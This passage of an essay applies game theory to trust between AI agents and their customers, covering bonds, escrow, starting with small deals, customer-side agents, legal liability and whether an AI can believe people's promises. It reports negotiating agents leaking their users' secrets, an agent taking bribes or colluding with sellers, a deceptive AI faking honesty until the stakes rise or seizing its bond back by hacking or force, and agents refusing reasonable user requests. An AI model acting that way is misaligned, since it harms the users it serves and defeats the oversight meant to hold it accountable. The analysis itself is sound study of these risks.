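A customer who holds the bond may be tempted to keep it, and Williamson warns that the holder can do so by provoking a breach or relying on a technicality. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the ugly one as a hostage, because her captor will be less eager to keep her. The equivalent for money is a bond that the holder must destroy after a breach. But victims would then receive nothing, so they would have little reason to complain.

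Williamson also points out that contracts can't foresee everything, so honest parties may disagree about whether one of them has broken the contract. He suggests that a knowledgeable arbitrator could settle such disputes. But an AI that knew far more than any available arbitrator might win cases it deserved to lose.

The bond's holder must also be beyond the reach of the stronger side. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of recovering its bond after a fraud by hacking, bribery or force. Its expected loss is then only a tenth of the bond, so the bond in the example must be about 391 instead of 39. The AI would also pay up to the full value of the bond to have a breach hidden, so an arbitrator must stand to lose more than that by taking a bribe.

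Customers and an AI would both have to trust whoever held the AI's bond, as merchants at Old Calabar had to trust the captains who held their pawns. A bank could hold the bond if the AI were stronger than its customers but weaker than the bank and the courts behind it. An AI stronger than all of them could take the bond back.

### Escrow and small first deals

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment and releases it when the goods arrive. If the rose wholesaler pays 2 into escrow before the grower ships, it can't keep both the roses and the money. The payoff from refusing to pay, b, falls from 3 to at most 1, the payoff from honest trade. Escrow requires a deposit of only 2, the price of the roses, far less than a bond of 39, because it prevents the fraud without relying on anyone to catch it afterwards.

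But someone still has to decide whether the roses arrived in good condition. With a credence good such as a repair, a customer who can't tell that the work was unnecessary will approve the payment anyway. So escrow mainly helps people who can tell they have been cheated but would otherwise have no recourse.

Traders can also limit their losses by starting with small deals. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), two partners don't know whether they can trust each other. They jointly set the stakes, and each separately chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other. They begin with low stakes and raise them over time. According to a summary of Watson's research, a partner who has nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may then cheat early, when little is at stake. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that good partners can build up cooperation this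 way however pessimistic they are at first.

A patient cheat can defeat this method by waiting. A cheat that plans to take whatever is at stake in one deal and then disappear will wait for the next deal if the stakes grow faster than it discounts the future. At a δ of 0.9, customers can raise the stakes by 11% each time without giving it a reason to wait, and can reach 1,000 times the original amount after about 66 deals. At a δ of 0.99, they can raise the stakes by only 1% each time, and reaching the same amount takes nearly 690 deals. If the cheat also profits from the honest deals it makes in the meantime, it has more reason to wait.

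Patience makes an AI value future trade more, which favours honesty, but it also lets a dishonest AI imitate an honest one for longer. Even if the first deals are small, the honesty condition must still hold once the stakes are high.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, tested how far to raise the stakes from one round to the next. Pairs of strangers played a prisoner's dilemma twice and proposed how to split a fixed total stake between the two rounds. Pairs earned the most when 60% of the stake was in the second round, and players moved towards that split with experience. Putting more in the second round makes cooperation in the first less informative, because a player who plans to cheat later gives up less by cooperating at first. It also makes betrayal in the second round more tempting. Players earned more when they had chosen a split like this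 themselves than when a computer had imposed it.

These players were people, many of whom seem to like cooperating when they expect others to do the same. An AI may not share that preference, and if it understood why its partner had started with small stakes, it would know how long to behave well before cheating.

Small deals test a trading partner's ability better than its honesty, because a partner can't fake skill it doesn't have but can act honestly in a small deal even if it is dishonest. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies buyers who place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to learn whether it could handle a large one.

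### An AI on the customer's side

An AI working for the customer could compare a mechanic's bill with thousands of others, read every clause of a contract and search for earlier complaints. If this raised q from 0.05 to 0.5, the bond in the example would fall from 39.1 to 3.1. Better detection would not lower the stronger side's outside option, u, but the AIs of many customers could lower it by warning one another and jointly refusing to buy, as a merchant guild did.

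How much such an AI can check depends on the task. Confirming that a part is new may be easier than confirming that the old one was worn out, especially if the mechanic has thrown the old one away. A far stronger seller could also learn which frauds a common type of checker misses and commit only those.

The customer's AI must also be loyal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an agent selling a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 but has told the agent not to reveal this. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent says $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500, and the agent agrees and adds that the owner seems eager to sell. It does this because its training encourages it to help whoever is talking to it, not because it has switched sides.

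Li and Shi tested 13 models in situations of this kind. Nine failed their users in less than 20% of trials. Three failed in 54% to 75%, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own users. On new tests, the better group still leaked private information in 18% of trials. Instructions or training reduced the leaks but made the models refuse more legitimate requests. Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agent negotiates bills for customers, so he has both experience of the problem and a commercial interest in it.

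In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a capable model can still be disloyal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revealed a tenant's budget and lease requirements while negotiating the rent. In other tests it changed its financial advice because of invented endorsements and false urgency, although it had information on how much ready cash its user needed. Huang and colleagues trained smaller models against another AI that tried to infer users' secrets from the models' output. This cut leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points and made the models' decisions more accurate.

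The results show that developers can improve loyalty, but the test used a fairly easy opponent. It didn't learn during training, and its only information about the user came from the agent. A far stronger opponent could adapt its questions and might already have information from other sources.

Some of an agent's disloyalty may come from the company that provides it. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), conversational AIs have no fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put a client's interests first. One could favour an advertiser over its user without saying so. People use an agent because they can't judge the deal themselves, so its advice is itself a credence good. Hiring a second agent from a competing company would help if the two made different mistakes and had different sponsors.

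The customer's agent might also collude with the seller. A seller who gains 2 by cheating can offer the agent up to 2 to keep quiet. The agent has reason to refuse only if it risks losing something worth more than the bribe, and the customer is unlikely to discover the bribe. Two copies of the same model might cooperate without a bribe if each cared about the other's success. The AI sellers in Andon Labs' simulations often broke their price-fixing agreements, so AI agents may be able to collude, but not reliably.

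If everyone has an agent, those who can pay for better ones will still have an advantage. In Anthropic's market, people with the weaker model got worse prices and didn't seem to notice. Suppose a better agent costs $200 and improves its user's price by 5%. It would save someone $25,000 on a $500,000 house, but only $1 on a $20 bicycle. People with more money at stake will therefore tend to buy the better agent, even if everyone is offered it at the same price.

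The relative strength of the two agents matters more for bargaining than for detecting fraud. An agent that can read a battery's true condition protects its user even if the seller's agent is cleverer. But when the agents bargain over the price, an upgrade to one side's agent can cancel an upgrade to the other's. Poorer users might do better with fixed prices, which leave the seller's agent nothing to negotiate.

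### Who answers for an AI agent?

Even a loyal agent with good evidence of fraud needs someone to hold responsible. Salib told Filan that reputation in today's economy rests on law. Banks, for example, must identify their customers and can blacklist suspected money launderers. The law thus provides reliable identities, which registries of AI agents can't yet offer. Filan said reputation is still useful where courts are too expensive. His phone had been stolen in Britain, and going back to pursue the case would have cost more than the phone.

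Reputation works best in small, close communities, and Salib cites those in Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law* as examples. A regular Amazon customer deals with Amazon every time but buys from many independent merchants, so he has less chance to punish any one merchant. Trade between an AI and millions of strangers would resemble those communities even less.

US courts can't hold an AI agent itself responsible under existing law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) sees the danger in agents that can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do.

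Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, thinks the word "agent" has misled people. According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), she regards an AI system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and not as the legal agent of either, however independently it works. If courts agree, a company that sells through an AI will probably be responsible for the sales, as it would be with any other software.

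That would still leave disputes between developers and users, and cases in which an AI did something neither intended. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of who must answer for harm to consumers wide open. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts say American law may not cover rogue agents. Members of Congress were drafting bills in October.

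A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google was liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The same reasoning might make a company answer for what its AI sales agent tells customers. But the case was about published information, so it doesn't settle who is bound by an agent's contracts or liable for its frauds. Contract law in the EU is also largely national, and courts in other member states could decide differently.

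Uncertainty about who is liable weakens the court penalty F. If only half of proven frauds lead to payment, the penalty has to be twice as large to deter fraud equally well. A bond avoids this problem because the money is set aside before anyone has to decide whether the developer, the user or nobody is to blame.

### Can an AI believe what people promise?

An AI may have as little reason to trust people as they have to trust it. The honesty condition then applies to people, since they are the ones tempted to cheat. An AI that its developer has shut down can't see whether the developer kept a promise, so q is close to zero. It also can't respond to a broken promise. Salib told Filan that the law would not forbid OpenAI's chief executive from taking all the coins in an AI's digital wallet, because by default they would be his. The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose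 would help, but people would run the courts and could repeal the rights.

An AI also can't easily tell whether an offer is real. Its developer can train it on false documents or send it invented messages, and an offer made as a test can look exactly like a genuine one. If people offer to reward an AI for admitting that it sabotaged research, and the offer is a trick, the AI may be retrained instead. Each fake offer researchers use in a test gives later AIs another reason to doubt real ones.

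The less an AI trusts people to keep their word, the more they have to promise it. If it would want at least 30 for its confession and thinks there is a 20% chance that they will keep their word, they have to promise it 150. A promise that large may be harder to believe, and the people making it may not have the authority to keep it. For example, a company can't bind a future government.

People could avoid some of these problems by paying immediately in a form they can't take back, such as computing time that the AI uses right away. But the risk then shifts to them unless the work they buy is easy to check right away. For longer agreements, a company could post a bond of its own with a holder it doesn't control. Small first deals could also help, since in Watson's model each side has doubts about the other.

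A developer might also keep its promises to old models to earn the trust of new ones. A model that has been shut down can't punish anyone, but later models could learn from the public record how people treated it and refuse to cooperate with a developer that had cheated. This would be a form of multilateral punishment. But the developer chooses what its models learn in training, so it could leave out its own broken promises.
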